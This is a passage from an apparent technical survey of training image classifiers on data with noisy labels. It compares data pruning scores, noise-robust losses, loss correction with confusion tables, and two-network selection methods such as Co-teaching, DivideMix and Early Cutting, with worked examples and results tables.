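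The CIFAR comparison favours their rule, because they set aside half the training set for the held-out network and the other methods did not use that half. However, they got similar speed-ups without extra data by training two small networks, each on a different half of the training set, and using each to score the half it had not seen. Clothing1M is a fairer test, because the held-out network trained on 10% of the same data that the other methods used. A ResNet-50 reached 69% accuracy there in 2 epochs instead of 30, although the held-out network was only 62% accurate.

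Counting epochs overstates the saving, because the network computes a loss for ten images for each one it trains on. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so selection adds about 3.3 steps' worth of work to every step. The method still needed 2.7 times less computation than random selection to match its best accuracy on Clothing1M, including the computation for the held-out network.

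### Scoring examples early: GraNd and EL2N

Data pruning removes part of a training set, before or during training, while trying to keep test accuracy. Toneva and colleagues' forgetting counts can identify nearly a third of CIFAR-10 as dispensable, but they take dozens of epochs to settle. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for scores that work after only a few epochs and proposed two:

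$$\text{GraNd}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_w L(x,y)\|_2, \qquad \text{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - e_y\|_2$$

GraNd is the length of the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights $w$. EL2N is the length of the error vector, which is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over networks with different random starting weights, and the experiments used ten.

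The argument for GraNd is that a training step moves the weights along the gradients of the examples in the batch, so leaving out an example with a small gradient barely changes the step or the loss on the other examples. An example with a large gradient may not matter either, because other gradients can cancel it. EL2N keeps only the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction error, which is a good approximation after a few epochs.

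The opening example had probabilities of 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for truck. If the label is "cat", the error vector is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) and its length is 0.42. If the label is "truck", the length is about 1.15. The length reaches its maximum of √2, or about 1.41, when the network is certain of a wrong class.

Paul and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest EL2N scores and retrained from scratch. They could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. For CIFAR-100 they could drop a quarter, but they report no loss in accuracy in one place and a loss of one percentage point in another. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed much more.

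The original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, confirmed the results for EL2N at epoch 20 but found that GraNd at initialisation was no better than removing examples at random. The original result came from a bug in the Flax library, which loaded the latest saved network instead of the untrained one. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. The corrected result is expected, because an untrained network gives every class roughly the same probability. With ten classes, every error vector then has a length of about 0.95, whatever the image and label.

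Paul and colleagues also tested whether the examples with the highest difficulty scores are the most valuable. They ranked CIFAR-10 by score and trained on a sliding window of 40% of the examples, starting from the lowest scores. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards harder examples, but the best window excluded roughly the 500 hardest, which included outliers, images taken from odd angles and some apparent label errors. With 10% of the labels randomised, the best window excluded more of the hardest examples. Someone with a reliable validation set can tune the window's position without knowing the noise rate.

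### How much data there is to start with

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that the best examples to keep depend on the size of the original dataset. They analysed a linear classifier, the student, trained on labels from another linear classifier, the teacher. Examples near the teacher's decision boundary are hard, and those far from it are easy. Keeping the hard examples works best when the original dataset has many examples per student weight. When it has few, keeping the easy ones works best, and keeping the hard ones is worse than choosing at random.

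An example far from the boundary shows the boundary's rough direction, which helps most when the student model has little training data. An example close to the boundary gives little information about its general direction but helps to fix its exact position. Sorscher and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 subsets chosen by EL2N and also found that the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the amount of data grew.

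They also predicted that pruning could change how quickly error falls as data grow. Test error normally falls as a power of the dataset size, so each further improvement needs many more examples. In the theory, error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept if only the hardest are kept and their share of the original dataset shrinks as that dataset grows. This depends on a good ranking of difficulty. If the classifier used for ranking is at an angle of 10° to the teacher, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain, and at 20° the limit is 46%.

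Sorscher and colleagues compared existing scores of example difficulty on ImageNet. Only a few matched the accuracy of the full dataset, and only when about 80% of the images were kept. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score was among the best. Another score, which needs far less computation, is found by clustering the outputs of a network pretrained without labels and treating images far from the nearest cluster centre as hard. It did about as well until only 70% to 80% of the images were left. All the scores removed more images from some classes than others, so Sorscher and colleagues had to partly rebalance the classes.

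In this theory the teacher's labels are always right, so every hard example carries correct information about the boundary.

### Why wrong labels break pruning

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, so 20% noise means 10,000 wrong labels. If all of them rank as hard, keeping only the hardest 25,000 pictures doubles the noise rate to 40%. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on test accuracy with symmetric noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the whole noisy dataset reached 65.3%.

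| Removed | Highest possible noise rate in the rest | Random | EL2N | Forgetting count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 61.8% | 59.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 58.1% | 46.9% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 67% | 50.1% | 19.3% | 59.3% |
| 80% | 100% | 44.3% | 11.0% | 50.1% |

Keeping the examples with the highest EL2N is worse than keeping a random subset at every level, and the gap widens as the possible noise rate rises. Forgetting counts work much better here. Mislabelled examples that the network fits late, like the crab in the six-epoch example, get low counts, so pruning removes them along with the easy pictures.

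That protection is unreliable. *Data Pruning*, a June 2026 preprint of a 2025 conference paper, tested both scores with 30% symmetric label noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset, and accuracy collapsed with both. The preprint ranks examples that the network never learns as the most forgotten, so keeping the most forgotten examples would keep many wrong labels. The two studies also used different networks and training settings, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

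### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Cho and colleagues' own score, DUAL, combines difficulty with uncertainty. Over a window of ten epochs it multiplies one minus the average probability of the given label by the standard deviation of that probability:

$$\text{DUAL} = (1-\bar p)\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j}(p_j - \bar p)^2}{J-1}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability at epoch $j$, $\bar p$ is its average and $J$ is the length of the window. The final score is the average of the window scores up to a chosen epoch, and pruning keeps the pictures with high scores. An easy picture scores low because $1-\bar p$ is small. A mislabelled picture scores low early in training because its probability stays near zero and hardly varies.

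The three pictures from the six-epoch example show why the score has to stop early. Treating the epochs so far as one window gives:

| Picture | DUAL after epoch 5 | DUAL after epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical lobster | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cluttered lobster | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Crab labelled "lobster" | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Selecting by score after epoch 5 would keep the cluttered lobster picture and drop the crab picture. At epoch 6 the network fits the crab's label, raising that label's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and the crab picture then has the highest score of the three.

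On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 wrong labels, pruning half the pictures with DUAL kept only 116 of those labels, whereas random pruning would keep about 5,000. Test accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 58.1% for random pruning and 65.3% for the full dataset. Pruning only 30% with DUAL raised accuracy to 75.4%. The wrong labels were symmetric, the easiest kind to detect, and Cho and colleagues did not test human errors. Their results for area under the margin are hard to use. Accuracy fell to 22.0% with half the data removed, which makes sense only if they kept the pictures with the lowest margins, but in the appendix they describe removing those pictures.

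In *Beyond Loss Values*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested dynamic pruning on human labelling errors. Dynamic pruning chooses a new subset at each epoch, so a picture that is dropped can return. One such method, InfoBatch, mostly removes pictures with below-average loss, so it tends to keep mislabelled ones. Qin and colleagues replaced the loss in InfoBatch's ranking with the correlation, over recent epochs, between a picture's loss and the average loss on a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

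Suppose the average clean loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 over four epochs. A hard picture whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9 has a correlation with that average close to 1, even though its loss is still high. A mislabelled picture whose loss climbs from 2.3 to 2.6, 2.9 and 3.0 has a correlation close to −1. The method would probably work less well for a hard picture whose loss stays flat for many epochs and falls only after the average has settled.

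With about half the data pruned on CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are human errors, test accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full training | 56.1% |
| One random half, fixed before training | 51.8% |
| A new random selection each epoch | 54.1% |
| InfoBatch, ranking by loss | 56.0% |
| InfoBatch, ranking by loss-curve correlation | 60.7% |

The gain depends on the underlying method. With SeTa, another dynamic method, the same change raised accuracy only from 55.7% to 56.3%. The change also requires a set of clean labels, which someone has to check.

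A third fix is to keep the typical pictures. *HyperCore* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network for each class to place that class's pictures near a central point and all others further away, then keeps the closest. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random wrong labels, training on half the data chosen this way gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for half chosen by GraNd and 90.8% for the full noisy dataset. On clean CIFAR-10, however, half the data chosen by HyperCore gave 92.3% and a random half 93.3%, so favouring typical pictures lowers accuracy when there are no wrong labels to avoid. Moser and colleagues did not report results for random pruning with noisy labels.

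*Data Pruning* tried the simplest fix, reversing the ranking to remove the highest-scoring examples first. With 30% noise, accuracy rose as the first examples were removed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as an ideal ranking that removes all the wrong labels before anything else. Symmetric noise makes this easy, and the user has to know that the dataset is noisy enough for the reversal to help. On a cleaner dataset, the reversed ranking would first remove hard examples with correct labels.

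### How random pruning compares

Random pruning is a strong baseline, particularly when little data remains. Cho and colleagues report results on clean labels for EL2N and for DUAL with an added sampling step. The step draws images at random, with probabilities that depend on the score and shift towards easier images as more data is pruned.

| Dataset (accuracy with all data) | Removed | Random | EL2N | DUAL with sampling |
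|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (78.9%) | 30% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 71.7% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 45.1% | 8.9% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet (73.1%) | 30% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 52.3% | 12.9% | 60.0% |

Removing a random 30% of ImageNet's images lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, so using a score to choose which images to remove can help only a little at that level. When 90% are removed, keeping only the hardest images severely reduces accuracy.

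*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less. The figures above agree for EL2N, but with 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, the sampling step raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 87.0%, above the 83.7% of random pruning. Most of EL2N's failure therefore came from keeping only the top-ranked examples.

*Data Pruning* attributes the failure to dependence between examples. If a dataset has 100 similar pictures of an airplane in a clear sky, each one is redundant and gets a low score. Removing any one of them is harmless, but removing all 100 leaves the network with no ordinary airplane pictures to learn from. Randomly pruning 90% of the dataset would keep about ten of them. In the preprint's tests on clean CIFAR-10 data, EL2N and forgetting counts beat random pruning by only about 2 points with 40% of examples removed,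 and did worse than random pruning when pruning was extreme.

Choosing a new random subset at each epoch works better than keeping the same one throughout training. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on clean CIFAR-100, with about half the data pruned, a new subset each epoch reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for a fixed subset and 78.2% for training on all the data. With 40% asymmetric label noise, it did better than training on all the data, with 64.8% accuracy against 63.3%. This is probably because the network sees each wrong label half as often and has less chance to fit it.

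Many pruning scores require a full training run on the whole dataset, so they save computation only if several networks are then trained on the pruned data. Cho and colleagues compute their DUAL score from only the first 30 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. With half the data removed, scoring and training together took 35.5% less time than one ordinary training run and reached the same accuracy.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

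Correctly labelled hard examples can also lower some measures of accuracy. An adversarial example is an image with tiny pixel changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training images at every step and trains on the result. Standard accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on adversarial ones.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest and trained adversarially on the rest.

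| Removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hard images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.5. Lee and colleagues attribute this to hard images lying close to the decision boundary, so that a small attack can push them across it and the network can fit the attacked versions only by memorising them. Consistent with this, a network trained with the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them classified 0% of them correctly.

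They also trained networks on the 10,000 hardest pictures alone and found them useful for ordinary training but almost useless for adversarial training. With ordinary training, the hardest pictures gave 77.6% test accuracy, close to the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, they gave 19.9% standard accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, and the robust accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing.

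Lee and colleagues did not check the hard pictures for wrong labels, but wrong labels are unlikely to explain the result. Probably fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, which is fewer than 500 in the training set. Even if all of those were among the 10,000 hardest pictures, they would make up less than 5% of them. And when Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest pictures random labels, robust accuracy hardly changed.

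Removing hard images improved robust accuracy until about 20% of the images were gone, after which accuracy declined. The best fraction to remove depended on the strength of the attack. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the hard images and soften their labels, training the network to be less confident on harder images.

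## Training with suspect labels: down-weighting, selecting and correcting

Softening a hard image's label keeps the image in training but limits what the network learns from the label. Many methods for noisy datasets make a similar compromise, because deleting every suspect example also deletes unusual examples that are labelled correctly. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, divides the methods that adjust the loss into four groups. Some correct the loss with a table of how often each class is mislabelled as another, some weight the examples, some mix the given label with the network's own prediction, and some learn the adjustment rule from data. Other methods change the loss function itself or choose which examples to train on. Nearly all these methods depend on networks learning most correct labels before most wrong ones, so they tend to fail on the same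 wrong labels.

### Losses that give less weight to doubtful labels

Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the given label's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that label. Examples with low $p$, including mislabelled ones, therefore produce the largest gradients on that logit.

Some other losses tolerate symmetric noise. Suppose a loss $L$ has the property that, for any prediction, its values over all $c$ possible labels add up to a constant $C$. With noise rate $\varepsilon$, the average loss on a picture whose true label is $y$ is

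$$(1-\varepsilon)L(y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}\big(C - L(y)\big) = \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon c}{c-1}\Big)L(y) + \text{constant}$$

The factor in front of $L(y)$ is positive as long as $\varepsilon < 1 - 1/c$, so the weights that minimise the clean loss also minimise the noisy one. Unlike cross-entropy, mean absolute error has this property, because it equals $1-p$ up to a factor of two and the values of $1-p_j$ always add up to $c-1$.

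But mean absolute error trains deep networks badly. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that on clean CIFAR-100 its best accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed a compromise:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is $1-p$. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so a label with a low probability counts for less. The push on the given label's logit is then $p^q(1-p)$:

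| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q = 0.7$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01. The gradient of mean absolute error is therefore about a hundredth the size of the cross-entropy gradient at the start of training, which probably explains much of its slow start.

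At a symmetric noise setting of 40%, the generalised loss with $q = 0.7$ raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100. With 40% asymmetric noise between similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, it lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.7%. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network gives high probabilities to wrong labels when the classes are similar, so a weight of $p^q$ barely reduces their influence. If the cluttered lobster and the mislabelled crab both have a probability of 5%, both get a weight of about 12%, so the weight, like the focal loss factor, does not distinguish between them.

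A truncated version of the loss is constant for examples with $p$ at or below a cut-off of 0.5, so they contribute no gradient. Because nearly every example would fall below the cut-off at first, Zhang and Sabuncu trained on all of CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs before truncating the loss, then updated the list of ignored examples every ten epochs. This version reached 82.3% with the asymmetric noise. When 40% of a CIFAR-10 training set consisted of randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures, which have no correct CIFAR-10 label, it scored 79.6%, compared with 62.9% for cross-entropy.

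Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, go further with two losses:

$$\text{Blurry} = -p^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad \text{Piecewise-zero} = \begin{cases} 0 & p \le c \\ -\log p & p > c\end{cases}$$

Blurry Loss reverses focal loss by giving hard examples less weight instead of more. When the network's probability $p$ for the given label is below $e^{-1/\gamma}$, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the network away from that label. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the threshold is 13.5%, so if the network gave the correct label "lobster" a probability of 5% on a cluttered photo, training would push it away from that label. Piecewise-zero Loss uses ordinary cross-entropy for one epoch, then ignores examples whose $p$ is below a cut-off $c$.

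Pellegrino and colleagues compared the losses mainly by training networks with each one and measuring how well confident learning or the average logit margin then found wrong labels. Their two losses beat the generalised loss in nearly every test. But they tuned $\gamma$ and $c$ for each problem and ran the rival losses at their published settings, so part of the advantage may come from the tuning.

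### Correcting the loss with a table of confusions

If the rate of each kind of labelling mistake is known, the loss can take it into account. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, use the noise table $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the chance that a picture of class $i$ gets label $j$. Their forward correction turns the network's probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the given label $y$, then applies cross-entropy:

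$$\text{loss} = -\log \sum_j T_{jy}\,p_j$$

Suppose annotators label 40% of airplanes "bird" and always label birds correctly. A network gives a photo labelled "bird" a 95% probability of being an airplane and 5% of being a bird. Ordinary cross-entropy uses the 5%, so the loss is 3.0. The corrected loss uses the probability that annotators would label the photo "bird", which is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43, so the loss is 0.84. Over 100 similar airplane photos, 40 of them labelled "bird", ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each photo a 60% probability of being an airplane. The corrected loss is lowest at 100%, because the annotators' error rate already accounts for the 40 "bird" labels.

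The backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of $T$. In the same example, a photo labelled "airplane" gets 1.67 times the loss for "airplane" minus 0.67 times the loss for "bird", and a photo labelled "bird" keeps its ordinary loss. Averaged over the labels that airplanes receive, this equals the clean loss, because the "airplane" loss has a weight of 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 and the "bird" losses cancel (0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4). However, the corrected loss on a single example can be negative, and the forward version usually worked better.

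Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on CIFAR-100, moving a share of each class's labels to the next class in the same broad group. A ResNet-44 reached 68.5% on clean labels.

| Loss | 20% asymmetric noise | 60% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| Forward correction, true table | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Forward correction, estimated table | 64.2% | 15.9% |

With the true table, the forward correction removed nearly all the harm, even when most labels were wrong. Estimating the table is the hard part. Patrini and colleagues train an ordinary network on the noisy labels, find the picture with the highest probability for each label, and treat it as a perfect example of that class. The network's probabilities for that picture become the class's row of the table. At 60% noise, most pictures labelled with a class belong to its neighbour, so the chosen picture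 probably does too, and the row describes the wrong class. A similar confusion may explain why forward correction with an estimated table scored 0.24%, far below guessing, on MNIST with 45% pairwise noise in the Co-teaching experiments described below.

A network can memorise wrong labels even when the table is correct. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a network large enough to fit each label separately still gets the lowest corrected loss by predicting every given label with certainty. In the airplane example, the loss on a photo labelled "bird" is 0.92 if the network is certain of "airplane" and zero if it is certain of "bird". A single per-class table also can't represent human errors that depend on the picture, such as those in CIFAR-10N.

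### Holding a network to its early predictions

Early in training, a network usually gives an airplane labelled "frog" a high probability of being an airplane. Early-learning regularisation, introduced in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), makes it costly to abandon that prediction. The method keeps a running average $t$ of the network's probabilities for each picture and adds a term to the loss:

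$$\text{loss} = -\log p_y + \lambda \log\big(1 - \langle p, t\rangle\big)$$

Here $\langle p, t\rangle$ is the sum, over all classes, of the product of the two probabilities for each class, so it is high when the current prediction agrees with the average. The logarithm falls as agreement rises, which lowers the loss.

Suppose the running average for the airplane labelled "frog" is 90% airplane and 10% frog, and $\lambda$ is 3. If the network keeps that prediction, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The cross-entropy is 2.3 and the extra term is −5.1, for a total of −2.8. If the network switches to 90% frog, the cross-entropy falls to 0.1, but the agreement drops to 0.18 and the extra term rises to −0.6, for a total of −0.5. The total loss is therefore lower if the network keeps its early answer.

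In the 2020 paper's experiments, using the running averages as targets with ordinary cross-entropy was not enough, because the averages eventually fitted the wrong labels too and accuracy fell.

*Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) states the method's assumption that the first epochs move the weights towards the correct solution. That is reasonable for an ordinary image of an airplane, but if the network's early prediction for the underwater penguin is "fish", the regularization term will discourage it from fitting the correct label, "bird".

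### Two networks that select examples for each other

Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest losses. When a single network selects the examples it trains on, its mistakes reinforce themselves. If it selects a mislabelled image, training on that image lowers the image's loss and makes it more likely to be selected again.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks with different random starting weights. For every batch, each network picks the pictures on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. If one network picks a mislabelled picture, the error does not feed straight back into it, and the other network may give the picture a high loss.

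The share of each batch to keep at epoch $e$ is

$$R(e) = 1 - \tau\,\min\!\Big(\frac{e}{10},\,1\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the noise rate. With 45% noise and batches of 128, the networks keep 99 pictures at epoch 5 and 70 from epoch 10 onwards. Keeping most of the data at first lets the networks learn the common patterns, and the share falls before they start to memorise wrong labels.

On MNIST, Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with ordinary training and with MentorNet. The version of MentorNet they used selects small-loss examples with a single network.

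| Noise | Ordinary training | One network (MentorNet) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| 50% symmetric | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 45% pairwise | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

The second network adds about a point with symmetric noise and almost seven with pairwise noise, where wrong labels are easier to mistake for correct ones.

Han and colleagues assume that the noise rate is known or can be estimated from validation data. Even with the right rate, dropping the examples with the highest losses discards some hard ones. Suppose a batch of 128 pictures has 26 that are mislabelled and 10 that are hard but correctly labelled, and all 36 have equally high losses. Dropping 26 of them removes about 19 mislabelled pictures and 7 hard ones, so the network still trains on about 7 mislabelled pictures and only 3 of the hard ones.

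### Treating suspect examples as unlabelled

A picture with a wrong label can still be useful for training. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) trains two networks, removing suspect labels but keeping the pictures. It learns from these pictures with techniques from semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data alongside labelled data.

1. **Warm up.** Both networks train on all the data with ordinary cross-entropy for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100.
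2. **Divide.** At each epoch, the method fits a mixture of two bell curves to each network's losses. The probability $w$ that an example belongs to the low-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct. Examples with $w$ of at least 0.5 count as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. Network A's division goes to B, and B's to A.
3. **Refine the labels that remain.** The new label is $w$ times the given label plus $1-w$ times the network's own prediction.
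4. **Guess the missing labels.** For unlabelled pictures, the method averages both networks' predictions over two randomly altered versions of the picture.
5. **Mix.** Each training input is a weighted blend of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

For instance, if the two bell curves are equally large, with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.2, an example with a loss of 0.4 has $w = 0.82$. Suppose its label is "lobster" and the network predicts 40% lobster and 60% crab. The refined label is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 89% lobster and 11% crab. DivideMix then sharpens it by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which gives 99% lobster and 1% crab.

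With asymmetric noise, where labels are swapped between similar classes, the networks quickly become confident in the wrong labels during the warm-up. Most losses then end up near zero, where a mixture model cannot separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. DivideMix therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out.

Unlike small-loss selection, DivideMix can still train on a hard picture after rejecting its label. But the label it guesses may be worse than the one it replaces. If both networks classify the underwater penguin as a fish, DivideMix discards the correct label "bird" and trains on "fish". Under heavy noise, the networks can also start assigning everything to one class. To prevent this, DivideMix adds a loss term that pushes the average prediction in each batch towards equal shares for all classes, but that target is wrong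 for a dataset in which some classes are rare.

### Wrong labels that a network learns early

All these methods rely on the network fitting mostly correctly labelled examples early in training. It does, but Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* that the mislabelled examples it fits early do more damage than other mislabelled examples.

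One experiment used CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, which left 30,000 correct labels and 20,000 wrong ones. A first network trained on all 50,000 pictures, and each picture's learning time was the first epoch by which the network had predicted the given label twice in a row. The 20,000 mislabelled pictures were sorted by learning time into five groups of 4,000, and each group was added to the 30,000 correctly labelled pictures. A new network then trained from scratch on each of the five sets.

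All five sets had the same noise rate, about 12%, but the network trained with the earliest-learned group had the lowest test accuracy. The result was the same on CIFAR-100. Yuan and colleagues call the early-learned errors "mislabelled easy examples".

They checked this with influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how one training example changes the loss on other pictures. A positive score means the example is harmful. On a clean validation set, the 4,000 mislabelled pictures learned earliest had an average score of 4.96, compared with 3.01 for the 4,000 mislabelled pictures learned latest and −2.22 for the 4,000 correctly labelled pictures learned earliest.

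Most mislabelled easy examples seem to have features that fit the wrong label. One is an airplane against a large area of sea, labelled "ship", and another is a CIFAR-100 picture with a mostly orange background, labelled "orange". To measure this, Yuan and colleagues took a network early in training on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. For each mislabelled picture, they divided its distance from the centre of its labelled class by its distance from the centre of its true class. A ratio below 1 means the picture lies closer to the wrong class.

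| | Median ratio | Closer to the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled easy examples | 0.83 | 53.8% |
| Other mislabelled examples | 3.92 | 5.4% |

A filter like Forouzesh and Thiran's, which looks for pictures far from the centre of their labelled class, would probably keep many of these errors. Starting from a better network does not help much either. Yuan and colleagues first trained a network on only the 30,000 correctly labelled pictures, but it still learned the earliest group much faster than the others.

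### The Early Cutting rule

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later state of the network to check the examples it learned first:

1. Train a network and keep the examples with the earliest learning times.
2. Take the earliest two thirds of them as candidates.
3. Go to the epoch at which the network begins to overfit. For each candidate, compute the loss, the confidence and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels.
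4. Remove the candidates that are in the top 10% for loss, the top 20% for confidence and the bottom 20% for gradient size.
5. Repeat for three rounds, then train a final network from scratch on what remains.

An early network might classify the airplane over the sea as a ship because of the blue background. By the later epoch it may have learned to recognise wings, and give 95% to "airplane" and 2% to "ship". The loss for the label "ship" is then 3.9 and the confidence is 95%, so the picture meets the first two conditions. Hard examples can also have a high loss and a confident wrong prediction, and the gradient condition is meant to spare them. If small changes to the pixels barely alter the loss, the prediction is stable and the label is more likely to be wrong.

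In a first test on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues selected 60% of the data by learning time, with and without the extra filter. With 40% instance-dependent noise, the filter removed 300 more examples, 91% of them mislabelled, and raised accuracy from 83.1% to 84.3%. With symmetric noise, it removed 98, 56% of them mislabelled, and accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.7%. Symmetric noise assigns wrong labels at random, and these rarely fit the image, so there are fewer of the mislabelled examples that the filter is meant to find.

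Yuan and colleagues warn that under severe noise or class imbalance, the filter might remove valuable pictures from rare classes, because correctly labelled hard examples from those classes may look like mislabelled easy examples.

### How the methods compare

Yuan and colleagues also ran a broad comparison, shown in the table below. Late Stopping, the group's earlier method, selects examples by learning time. Regroup Median Loss replaces each example's loss with an estimate that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The methods in the last three rows use semi-supervised learning, and the early-learning regularisation row is for ELR+, an extended version of that method.

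| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent | CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent | CIFAR-100N, 40% human errors | ImageNet, 40% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 82.8% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 83.1% | 55.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Co-teaching | 81.9% | 59.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Late Stopping | 88.3% | 61.7% | 57.3% | 71.4% |
| Regroup Median Loss | 89.7% | 67.3% | 57.9% | 69.0% |
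| Early Cutting | 90.8% | 69.9% | 66.5% | 73.3% |
| Early-learning regularisation (ELR+) | 92.2% | 72.6% | not reported | not reported |
| DivideMix | 93.0% | 71.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Early Cutting, semi-supervised | 95.5% | 75.4% | not reported | not reported |

The type of label noise matters as much as the training method. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the generalised loss beat cross-entropy by 4.4 points. With instance-dependent noise, its lead was only 0.3 points, and co-teaching did slightly worse than cross-entropy.

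DivideMix, from 2020, still beat the supervised version of Early Cutting on both CIFAR datasets. Adding semi-supervised learning to Early Cutting raised its accuracy by about five points, far more than its extra filter did in the first test. So training on the suspect pictures without their labels seems to help more than choosing the trusted ones slightly better.

Yuan and colleagues re-ran the competing supervised methods with consistent settings, which removes differences in network and training schedule, but they took some of the figures for the semi-supervised methods from an earlier paper. They also designed the winning method, and its advantage comes from more than the new filter. Their full procedure trains two networks that learn from each other's predictions and averages the weights over time, which probably explains much of the difference between the 84.3% in the first test and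 the 90.8% in the table.

Early Cutting's lead was also uneven. It beat the next best method by eight points on CIFAR-100N, but by only 1.2 points on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N. On CIFAR-100, Early Cutting took about 15 hours on one graphics card, compared with about four for Regroup Median Loss. A single-round version took nine hours and reached 69.5%.

### Tuning without clean labels

Every method above has settings to choose, such as $q$, $\lambda$ or the share of data to keep. Researchers working on a benchmark can choose them using clean labels, which someone with a noisy dataset usually doesn't have. Choosing them this way can make a method look better than it would be in practice.

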